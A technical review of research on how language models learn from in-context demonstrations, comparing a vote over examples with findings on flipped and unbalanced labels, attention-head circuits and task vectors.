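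The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels swapped. A plain vote is tied at 16 to 16 in both conditions, so it can't explain the change. A similarity-weighted vote that started at 90.3% would have fallen to 9.7%, so the model's drop was about 84% as large. We would expect this smaller drop if prior knowledge occasionally outweighed the examples.

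Other models moved less. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell no lower than about 50%, as if the prompt and their prior knowledge had equal influence. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on instructions, did not fall clearly below guessing at any size.

Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to override prior knowledge to scale, and among models of the same family the larger ones did follow flipped labels more. But size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not reverse its answers, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. That model had also received training on instructions, the very thing that seemed to hold Flan-PaLM back. (Attention heads offer a more detailed account of how size matters, which the next section takes up.)

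The same team replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". A pure vote would not be affected, since it ignores what labels mean. Large models came close to this, losing little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion. Training on instructions raised the smallest PaLM's average with these arbitrary labels by 9.6 points, but it also made meaningful labels harder to reverse.

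Kossen and colleagues disagree with this account for both small and large models. They used as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold and found that even models with seven billion parameters changed their predictions in response to flipped labels, while large models did not fully overcome their training. Accuracy on the flipped task rose above chance, but the predicted probabilities stayed less decisive than with normal labels and eventually stopped improving. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference later.

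They also tried the labels A and B, with A meaning "negative" in some prompts and "positive" in others. Models learned both versions equally easily, more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. If models only counted votes, they would learn all of these equally fast. The difference in speed makes sense if prior knowledge helps with normal labels, favors neither meaning of A and B, and works against flipped labels. The levelling off also fits the formula above, because a label's share of the vote cannot exceed one, however many demonstrations there are.

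A further test changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts began with normal labels and ended with flipped ones, others did the reverse, and others alternated. After equal numbers of normal and flipped labels, predictions favoured whichever rule came last. Neither a plain vote nor a similarity-weighted one takes order into account, though one could add a term for position.

Two papers from late 2025 show that the question of model size is still open. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested flipped labels on transformers, Mamba models, and hybrids of the two. Mamba models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. All the models, even those with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned the flipped relationship on tasks that involve understanding a given text. The attention-based models gained most from additional examples.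 Attention seems to help models follow flipped labels but isn't necessary for it, which counts against any claim that in-context learning is simply an attention-weighted vote.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the opposite position on small models, arguing that their predictions stay tied to the usual meanings of the label words. It cites earlier work in which those meanings were hard to reverse in smaller models, even with hundreds of demonstrations, and other work in which changing a label from "positive" to "great" shifted accuracy by tens of points. Part of the disagreement may be about the standard of success, since a model can improve on a task with flipped labels and still be far from a full reversal.

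### Unbalanced labels

In-context learning looks most like a majority vote when one label is more common in the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 tended to give answers that were frequent in the prompt, which they called majority label bias. Given four film reviews as demonstrations, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters strongly favoured the sentiment more common among them, even though the queries were half positive and half negative.

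The same bias appeared when the model completed facts, such as where a person was born. It repeated one of the four demonstrated answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct in only 24.7% of cases. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore mistaken repetitions. But about half of its answers were not among those four, so a vote over the examples could not have produced them.

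Recency bias could overcome the majority. When three positive reviews preceded one negative review, the model classified nearly 90% of the queries as negative, whereas a majority vote would have classified them all as positive. When the examples were facts, the model over-repeated the answer from the last example by 16.1 percentage points and the answer from the first by 8.5.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It estimates the bias of a prompt by replacing the query with something that has no content, such as "N/A":

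1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by "N/A", and record the probability $p_{\text{cf}}(R)$ of each label $R$.
2. Run it on the same demonstrations followed by the real query, and record $p(R)$.
3. Choose the label with the largest ratio $p(R)/p_{\text{cf}}(R)$.

In their example, a prompt with one negative and one positive review gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose that a real query then gets 58% for positive. The ratios are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. (In practice they averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol.)

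With eight film-review demonstrations, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. With four news-topic demonstrations, it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. These gains are good evidence against a plain vote, which ignores the query. A plain vote would give "N/A" and a real review the same probabilities, so dividing one set by the other would make every label tie. The biased model's probabilities must already have depended on the content of the reviews, but the bias pushed many reviews over the threshold to the wrong label.

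Only part of the improvement comes from undoing majority label bias. Calibration also raised the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews from 57.2% to 71.4% without any demonstrations, by correcting its preference for certain words. We also cannot tell from the gains whether the surviving information came from prior knowledge or from a similarity-weighted vote, since such a vote also responds to the query.

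Newer models still show the bias. *BiasICL* (2025) tested vision-language models on detecting malignant skin disease and collapsed lungs in medical images. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the models diagnosed disease more often as the share of positive examples rose, mostly in a nearly straight line. Under a plain majority vote, they would have switched from never diagnosing disease to always diagnosing it at the halfway point. We would expect a gradual change if each label shifts the answer slightly, or if the examples most similar to the image can sometimes outweigh the majority.

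How much the majority label affects the answer depends on the model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, measured the association between the majority label in four film-review demonstrations and the model's answer. This association was weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

### When every label is the same

Liu tested the most extreme label imbalance by giving all eight demonstrations the same label and then asking about a member of the other class. In the main task, every demonstration had the label "cat", and the query described a dog with phrases such as "barks, fetches sticks". Liu counted the model as correct if it gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

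| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so several of these models did poorly even with balanced labels. But Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B scored 90–100% with no demonstrations, so eight identical labels were enough to override a distinction they could make unaided. Three of the models were also tested on sentiment, temperature and size, and across all four tasks they scored 64 to 100 points lower with identical labels than with balanced ones.

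When all the labels in the prompt are the same, every kind of vote predicts 0% accuracy on queries with a different answer. The predictions vary between kinds of vote when one label is different. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs, whereas a plain vote would recognise none. The effect of the differing label depended on its position. One correct demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

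Liu proposes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers. When the labels came from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". However, "dog" was about as improbable in a related test without demonstrations, presumably because nothing in the prompt suggested an animal. Its low probability therefore does not show that the nonsense labels suppressed "dog".

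The four-animal task is a better test, and its results do not support the idea that a model can answer only with labels shown in the prompt. When "dog" was missing from the demonstrated labels but "cat", "bird" and "fish" were present, Pythia-1B labelled 1% of the dogs correctly, Llama-3.2-1B 44% and Qwen3-8B 46%. The missing label was at a disadvantage, but two of the three models could still produce it, which a pure vote over the examples could not do.

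The results for calibration are similar. When every example was labeled "cat", calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the remaining 40 points as a failure that calibration cannot fix, but this model scored only 56% with balanced labels. Calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic but left it at 0% on a negation task.

Liu also looked inside the models, applying Llama-3.2-1B's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer favoured. Layers 9 to 11 of 16 favoured the correct animal almost every time, even when the labels were unanimously wrong. By layer 14, the rate had dropped to 0%, compared with 49% for balanced labels. In Pythia-1B, copying attention outputs from a balanced prompt into three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's own 0.443. The labels seem to override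 prior knowledge late in the computation, which is how a vote added to a prior could work.

These were all base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Instruction-trained models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points on the same bare prompts. Putting the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's usual chat format reduced its gap to 18 points, so the effect may be much weaker in ordinary use.

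### Can a model say which label is the majority?

A model that is easily swayed by the majority may still be unable to name the majority when asked. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested something close to this with passages that mentioned two kinds of animal, such as cats and dogs, in different numbers. Asked which appeared more often, Qwen3-8B was right on 51.4% of 136 test prompts, no better than guessing.

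The counts were nevertheless present in the model's activations. Garcia fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to estimate how many times the first animal appeared. Its estimates were nearly perfect ($R^2$ = 0.9998, where 1 means an exact match). When Garcia used the probe's estimate to raise the score of the corresponding answer, accuracy rose to 100%. Using random directions instead of the probe's left accuracy at 49.4%.

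Garcia's explanation is that the model stores the count in a direction that barely affects its output. Each possible next token has a vector in the output layer, and the token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the final activations. The direction that encoded the count was almost at right angles to these vectors, with a cosine of 0.003.

Garcia describes the majority experiment as exploratory. It used one random seed and tested only the model's immediate answer. On related counting questions in ordinary prose, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time when it could generate a short reply, so the result does not mean the model cannot count.

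A model can be swayed by the majority label even when it fails to name it, because the two require different computations. A majority can bias the answer if each "cat" label adds a little to the score of "cat" as the next word. Seven labels add more than one does, so the output shifts without the model comparing two totals. To answer Garcia's question, the model has to work out both totals, compare them and turn the result into the name of an animal.

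The layout of the prompt may matter too. The animals in Garcia's prompts appeared in the middle of a passage, whereas demonstration labels are easy to copy because they appear where the next answer belongs. So the model's failure on the explicit question is not evidence against an implicit vote. Its accurate internal count is not evidence for one either, because Garcia did not test whether the model uses that count when it classifies a new example.

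## What do attention heads do with the examples?

Several computations can produce answers that look like the result of a vote, so researchers have also traced how the model carries label information from the examples to the answer. Much of this work starts from the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable.

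This takes two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head makes its query vector from the current token, "Mrs", and its key vectors from the copied information. The key at "Dursley" matches, so that position gets most of the attention.
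3. The value vector at that position carries the word itself, and the head's output raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

A group of parts that work together like this is called a circuit. This circuit doesn't depend on what the words are, so induction heads can complete even repeated sequences of random tokens. They also make predictable mistakes. After a model acquired induction heads during training, it became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had so far mentioned only "Mrs Dursley".

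A prompt with demonstrations rarely contains the query word for word, so exact matching is not enough. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some induction heads match on meaning instead, which they compared to a nearest-neighbour method. In their best example, from a model with 13 billion parameters, each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number from 0 to 3 for the type of pair. At the end of a new line, one head's attention was close to a similarity-weighted vote over the earlier lines. About 65% of it went to the numbers after lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it had been spread evenly over the numbers.

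The evidence that such heads explain in-context learning in general is much weaker for large models than for small ones. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no removal experiments for their full-size models. Their main evidence there was that induction heads appear at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, and they rated this evidence "medium, correlational". They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and the text need not contain any demonstrations.

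Later removal experiments on larger models seem to conflict. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a few induction heads in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, and the examples no longer helped much on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested twelve models and found that some induction heads also help to produce task vectors, which the next section covers. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the heads most important for task vectors hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that task-vector heads mattered more than induction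 heads in all three of its models, although the importance of induction heads varied by design.

These studies identify induction heads by how they handle literal repetition, which may miss heads that match on meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that removing the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about a nat. These heads had been suppressing the ones that retrieve labels. The failure of the literal-copying test therefore doesn't show whether other heads copy labels from similar examples.

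### Bias as a sum of attention

For a head to copy the right label, the label's position must contain some information about the sentence before it. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that a model's early layers collect information from each demonstration at the position of its label word, and that later layers use this information to predict the answer.

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Large, in which one head's key vectors described the inputs and its value vectors contained the labels. The prompt labelled "love" and "like" as "bar", labelled "eight" and "two" as "foo", and ended with "one". Yu and Ananiadou translated the head's vectors into the vocabulary words closest to them. At the label after "love", the key translated to "kisses", "goddess" and "love", and the value to "BAR" and "Barron". At the label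 after "two", the key translated to words including "three", "two" and "twelve", and the value to "foo".

They then tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on sentences from five datasets, using two demonstrations for each label. In each model they found six heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar". Disabling the six heads that favoured the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But disabling Llama's "foo" heads raised its accuracy from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was correct. The heads seem to matter more for the balance between the labels than for telling the sentences apart.

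Some of the accuracy that depended on these heads may have come from recency bias. The last two demonstrations in every prompt had the correct label, so a model that repeated the most recent label would have scored 100%.

Yu and Ananiadou attribute majority label bias to the total attention each label receives. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, removing a "foo" demonstration leaves less total attention on "foo" and more on "bar". Amplifying what the heads copied from the rarer label reduced the changes in accuracy caused by this bias by 29.1% in Llama and 14.9% in GPT-J, so most of the bias remained. They attribute recency bias to positional information in the attention scores, which favours later labels. Removing this information from the twelve heads reduced the variation in accuracy between different orders of the demonstrations by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J.

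*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for both biases, based on Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to the demonstrated labels did not clearly favour the correct one. Most heads copied label information almost at random, which produces a bias towards the most frequent label. Most heads therefore do something close to a plain majority vote, and a minority do something closer to a similarity-weighted vote. The models' internal representations of two texts were also more alike when the texts were close together in the prompt, whatever their content. This produces the recency bias, because demonstrations near the query match it better than their content warrants.

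The same study found that the model collects its information about each input mainly at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:", and then copies it to the label, even if the label is wrong. A simple classifier fitted to the 70-billion-parameter model's activations at layer 34 was right 84.27% of the time, compared with 66.19% for the full model. The classifier had 256 labelled examples and the model had only four, but the gap still shows that the activations already distinguished the classes well.

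Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the query to the labels in the demonstrations, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. Without blocking, accuracy was 68.55% with four demonstrations and 50.65% with none. Blocking the labels lowered the four-demonstration accuracy to 58.33%, while blocking the same number of random connections lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Reading the labels directly therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain from the demonstrations, and the rest comes from other mechanisms.

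### How Gao and Gao traced a label to the answer

Gao and Gao give the most detailed account so far, covering the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They swapped activations between pairs of nearly identical prompts. If a swap changes the margin about as much as changing the text does, the swapped activations carry the relevant information. As a control, they repeated the main interventions with random heads from the same layers.

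In one experiment, the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. In another, they kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class. The table shows the change in Qwen's margin, in nats, and how much of that change the researchers could reproduce through the keys or values of the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply.

| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Through the keys | Through the values |
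|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Change the class of one sentence | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

These effects are the evidence that the value holds the label and the key holds the class of the label's sentence, as described earlier. Each label position works like an entry in a lookup table. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers create the key by attending from the label back to its sentence.

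When the researchers replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats on average. They concluded that the sentence affects the answer only through its class. A vote based on detailed similarity would give a close paraphrase of the query more weight than another sentence of the same class. The small average change doesn't rule out such a vote, because gains from sentences closer to the query could cancel losses from more distant ones.

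The table can only use classes that the model already represents. Qwen did no better than chance on rules such as whether a word has an even or odd number of letters, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. When the researchers added the missing class signal to the query and the matching labels by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the heads that retrieve labels could work once they had a usable key.

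#### Finding the matching labels

At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads compare the query's class with the stored keys and copy the labels of the keys that match. They are induction heads that match on class instead of on a repeated word. In Qwen, two heads supplied about 40% of the information about the query's class. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, which is roughly the entire margin on such prompts. Removing twenty random heads changed it by 0.02 nats.

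No single reader was essential. The most important one accounted for only 0.09 nats, and no head of any kind added more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer. The answer is therefore a sum over many heads as well as many demonstrations. But the heads aren't interchangeable. After the researchers removed seventeen of the twenty readers, amplifying the other three recovered only part of the loss.

The reader heads don't always retrieve a label. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. These heads mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. Whether they attend to the sink or to the labels depends largely on whether any label has appeared twice. Qwen retrieved the correct label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still retrieve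 a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated.

Sixteen heads in Qwen's early layers detect repeated labels and contribute to an internal signal that Gao and Gao call the gate. When Gao and Gao added this signal to prompts without repeated labels, three of the main readers attended less to the sink relative to matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. A random signal of the same strength changed this relative attention by at most 0.2 nats. In Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the added signal raised the margin by 0.25 to 1.75 nats, though the smallest increase was not clearly different from zero.

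The gate is weaker in Llama, which gave a label in 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama and SmolLM3, removing the repeat detectors changed the gate signal, but the answers did not show the expected pattern. The link from detecting a repeat to answering correctly is therefore well supported only in Qwen.

A gate may be useful because most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label would usually be wrong. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. A gate appeared only when labels that never repeated were useless for predicting the answer.

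#### Why the last label counts for more

Reader heads also attend more to later labels. In Qwen, the last label got roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start (a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats). A further group of 24 heads, the "brakes", works against the most recent label. Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, because the brakes also weaken correct copies. However, it left the model biased towards the last label.

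A model shows recency bias when its brake heads don't fully cancel its reader heads' bias toward recent examples, which may be why recency bias varies so much between models. Even in Qwen, the two cancel only on average. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

Other tasks show a similar dependence on position. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that the heads that build task vectors weight ordinary demonstrations largely by recency. When some demonstrations fit several tasks, these heads attend more to those that fit only one. Weighting votes by similarity to the query would not by itself produce this preference.

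Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted one demonstration at a time in tasks where the model had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points, and models remained vulnerable even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. When the corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. In an equal vote over the rules, the corrupted rule would have lost. The paper traces the problem to early and middle heads that attend too much to certain positions and to late heads that favour the wrong rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

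### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao describe the share $m$ of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels with a formula that can be written as

$$m = \frac{a N_+}{a N_+ + N_- + c}.$$

$N_+$ is the number of demonstrations whose class matches the query's, and $N_-$ is the number of other demonstrations. The constant $a$ is how many times more attention the head gives to a matching label than to a non-matching one, so a score difference of $L$ makes $a = e^L$. The constant $c$ is the combined weight of the sink and the rest of the prompt, relative to a weight of 1 for each non-matching label. The formula follows from the softmax if the matching labels all share one score and the non-matching labels all share another. Experiments need to test whether one set of constants can describe a real head across different prompts.

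Take $a = 4$ and $c = 10$. These constants are only illustrative. For a balanced prompt with twelve demonstrations,

$$m = \frac{4 \times 6}{4 \times 6 + 6 + 10} = 0.60.$$

The same calculation for unbalanced prompts gives:

| Matching / non-matching demonstrations | Attention on matching labels | Attention on other labels | Attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 / 9 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
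| 2 / 10 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A plain majority vote would tie in the balanced case and choose the wrong label in the other two. This head favours the correct label when more than one in five demonstrations match, so it still does so with three matching and nine non-matching demonstrations, but not with two and ten.

The head in the example is close to the sharpest label-reading heads in Qwen, which put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on matching labels in balanced two-class prompts. A more typical label-reading head gives a matching label only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention as a non-matching one, a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 nats. Even at 1.5, two in five demonstrations would have to match for their labels to get half the head's attention, so with three matching and nine non-matching, it would mostly copy the wrong label. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that many heads copy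 labels with little regard for the query. Qwen's final feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, push the prediction further towards the most frequent label.

With constants fitted separately to each head, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one demonstration. However, the researchers varied the number of matching labels by changing the number of classes. They always used the same number of demonstrations from each class, so the unbalanced rows above go beyond what they tested.

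The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Its median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and it predicted too much attention on matching labels for more than 90% of heads. One Qwen reader put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. The formula predicts an increase to about 0.25.

Extra examples seem to share a nearly fixed amount of attention. In this case, three more matching labels barely increased the total, and the average attention per matching label fell from 0.030 to 0.021, so these heads do not simply count examples. A similar effect may be part of why each added demonstration helps less. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the amount is nearly fixed.

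### Where word meaning enters

With meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", the answer depends on prior knowledge as well as on the demonstrations. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt with the normal labels and again with the labels exchanged. If $M_{\text{normal}}$ and $M_{\text{flipped}}$ are the two margins, measured in favour of the label that the demonstrations support, then

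$$R = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meanings of the words. The two add up with normal labels and oppose each other with flipped ones. These were the results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats:

| Parameters | Normal labels | Flipped labels | $R$ (demonstrations) | $P$ (word meaning) |
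|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but that of the demonstrations grows more. The two cancel out almost exactly in the smallest model, while in the largest the demonstrations' influence is stronger by about a nat. This may explain why larger models follow flipped labels more readily. Readers, brakes and a working gate were present at every size, so the change required no new component, only a change in the strength of existing ones. The combined effect of the brakes that hold back word meaning rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

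We could calculate $R$ and $P$ for any model, so the split doesn't prove that the model computes two separate quantities and adds them. The removal experiments are better evidence. Disabling feed-forward layers outside the circuit worsened predictions by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels but only 1.1 with invented ones, so the model's use of word meaning depends heavily on parts that aren't needed to look up a label.

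More heads also took part in copying when the labels were meaningful. The original set for Qwen preserved only about a quarter of $R$, and the researchers had to add 110 heads to recover nearly all of it. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B, both parts of the margin were about two and a half times as large, and the ratio between them was almost the same. The heads found in the base model still accounted for 79% of $R$.

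### How much of this is a vote?

The central step is close to a weighted vote. Reader heads copy labels from the demonstrations, weight each by attention, and add the copies together. Changing the class of a demonstration changed the answer mainly through these heads. In Qwen, twenty reader heads carried 60% of the effect with one pair of invented labels. Reader heads carried all of the effect in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Gao and Gao call this retrieval and report no step that resembles rule fitting or gradient descent.

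The vote decides less than the majority-vote claim suggests. The model already distinguishes complaints from compliments, and it marks both the stored keys and the query accordingly. The demonstrations then determine which of the two goes with "foo". Similarly, in the bird experiment, correct labels helped Qwen name species that its activations already distinguished. The process can still be called a similarity-weighted vote if the similarity measure includes the class itself, but most of the classification happens before the vote.

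The gate and the brakes are harder to fit into a voting rule. A similarity-weighted vote can pick a winner from one example per class, but Qwen usually fails to retrieve the right label until some label repeats. The brakes give the latest label a negative contribution, which the voting rules defined earlier don't allow. We could add terms for repetition, position and word meaning until the formula matched the circuit, but it would no longer be a simple vote among examples.

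There is good evidence that the heads in this account carry out most of the computation at the end of the prompt. When the researchers kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active at that position and replaced the output of the others with their output on a comparable prompt, the margin on invented labels was 0.89 to 1.26 nats higher than in the intact model. When they kept a random set of the same size instead, the margin was 0.64 to 0.98 nats lower than in the intact model. The improvement makes sense if many of the replaced heads normally lower the margin. However, all heads remained active at earlier positions, so the test does not show that the same 189 heads can build the lookup table.

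The main experiments covered short texts, two classes, mostly single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations. The attention formula already fails on longer prompts, and Gao and Gao did not study instructions, longer answers or tasks with many classes in detail. Copying also can't explain answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model trained with much less incentive to copy could still learn tasks with such answers from demonstrations.

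## How can a model give an answer that no example contains?

Language models often give correct answers that appear in none of their demonstrations, which no vote could do. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate this with a short prompt:

```
Apple -> Red
Lime -> Green
Corn ->
```

The model answers "Yellow", although the only labels in the prompt are "Red" and "Green".

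Hendel and colleagues suggest that the model works in two steps. It compresses the demonstrations into a vector $v$ that stands for the task, here naming the colour of a food, and then applies the task to the query:

$$v = A(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n), \qquad \hat{y} = f(x, v).$$

The query $x$ appears only in the second step, whereas in a similarity-weighted vote the model needs the query to weight the demonstrations. If the two-step account is right, researchers should be able to take $v$ from one prompt and use it in another that has no demonstrations.

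### Moving a task between prompts

For a task such as finding antonyms, the basic method works like this:

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and save its activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on a new query alone, such as "big →".
3. Put the saved activation in place of the one at the new arrow, in the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

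The saved activation cannot contain the answer for "big", because that word was not in the first prompt. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-13B on tasks including translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Average accuracy without demonstrations was 10.28%, and inserting vectors taken from ten-demonstration prompts raised it to 72.26%. Ordinary prompts with two demonstrations gave almost the same accuracy, 72.92%, and those with four gave 81.52%.

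Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from a few attention heads instead of a whole activation:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might go with "down", which made the model less accurate.
3. On the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
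4. They chose the heads with the largest effect across tasks and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

They called the sum a function vector. For GPT-J they used only ten of the 448 heads. These heads attend mostly to the demonstrated answers, just as a voting head would. The researchers added the vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and obtained these accuracies over six tasks:

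| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of that success the vector restores. The vector restores much more when the prompt includes shuffled demonstrations. Shuffling removes the rule but keeps the format and the kind of word to answer with, which the vector alone seems to convey less reliably.

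The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

### Is the vector just a list of likely words?

Something like voting might still explain "Yellow". Attention adds vectors, and the sum of the vectors for "Red" and "Green" could raise the probability of every colour word. The model's association of corn with yellow could then make "Yellow" the most likely of these.

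Todd and colleagues tested this idea by translating each task vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The vector for naming capitals favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", as the idea predicts. They then built substitute vectors that matched the original's scores for its top 100 words. For capitals, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy and the original 83.2%. For antonyms, the substitute reached only 4.8% and the original 48.2%. Promoting the right kind of word can therefore explain much of the success with capitals, and perhaps with colours, but very little of the success with antonyms. (Matching the scores of the whole vocabulary gave 39.6% for antonyms but only 29.0% for capitals, so word scores are an unreliable guide to what a vector does.)

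The vector also can't be a fixed step from one word to another. The course notes *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) mention antonyms as a counterexample. If adding $v$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that the vectors had much less effect when added in late layers. This suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer.

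Some vectors can be combined. The researchers took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". When they gave GPT-J the resulting vector, it named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of that task. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms and French translation.

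### A task that defeats a single vector

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the others. In a simplified linear model, the blend has an input $\bar{x}$ and an answer $\bar{y}$, each a weighted sum over the demonstrations. Apart from a constant, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x).$$

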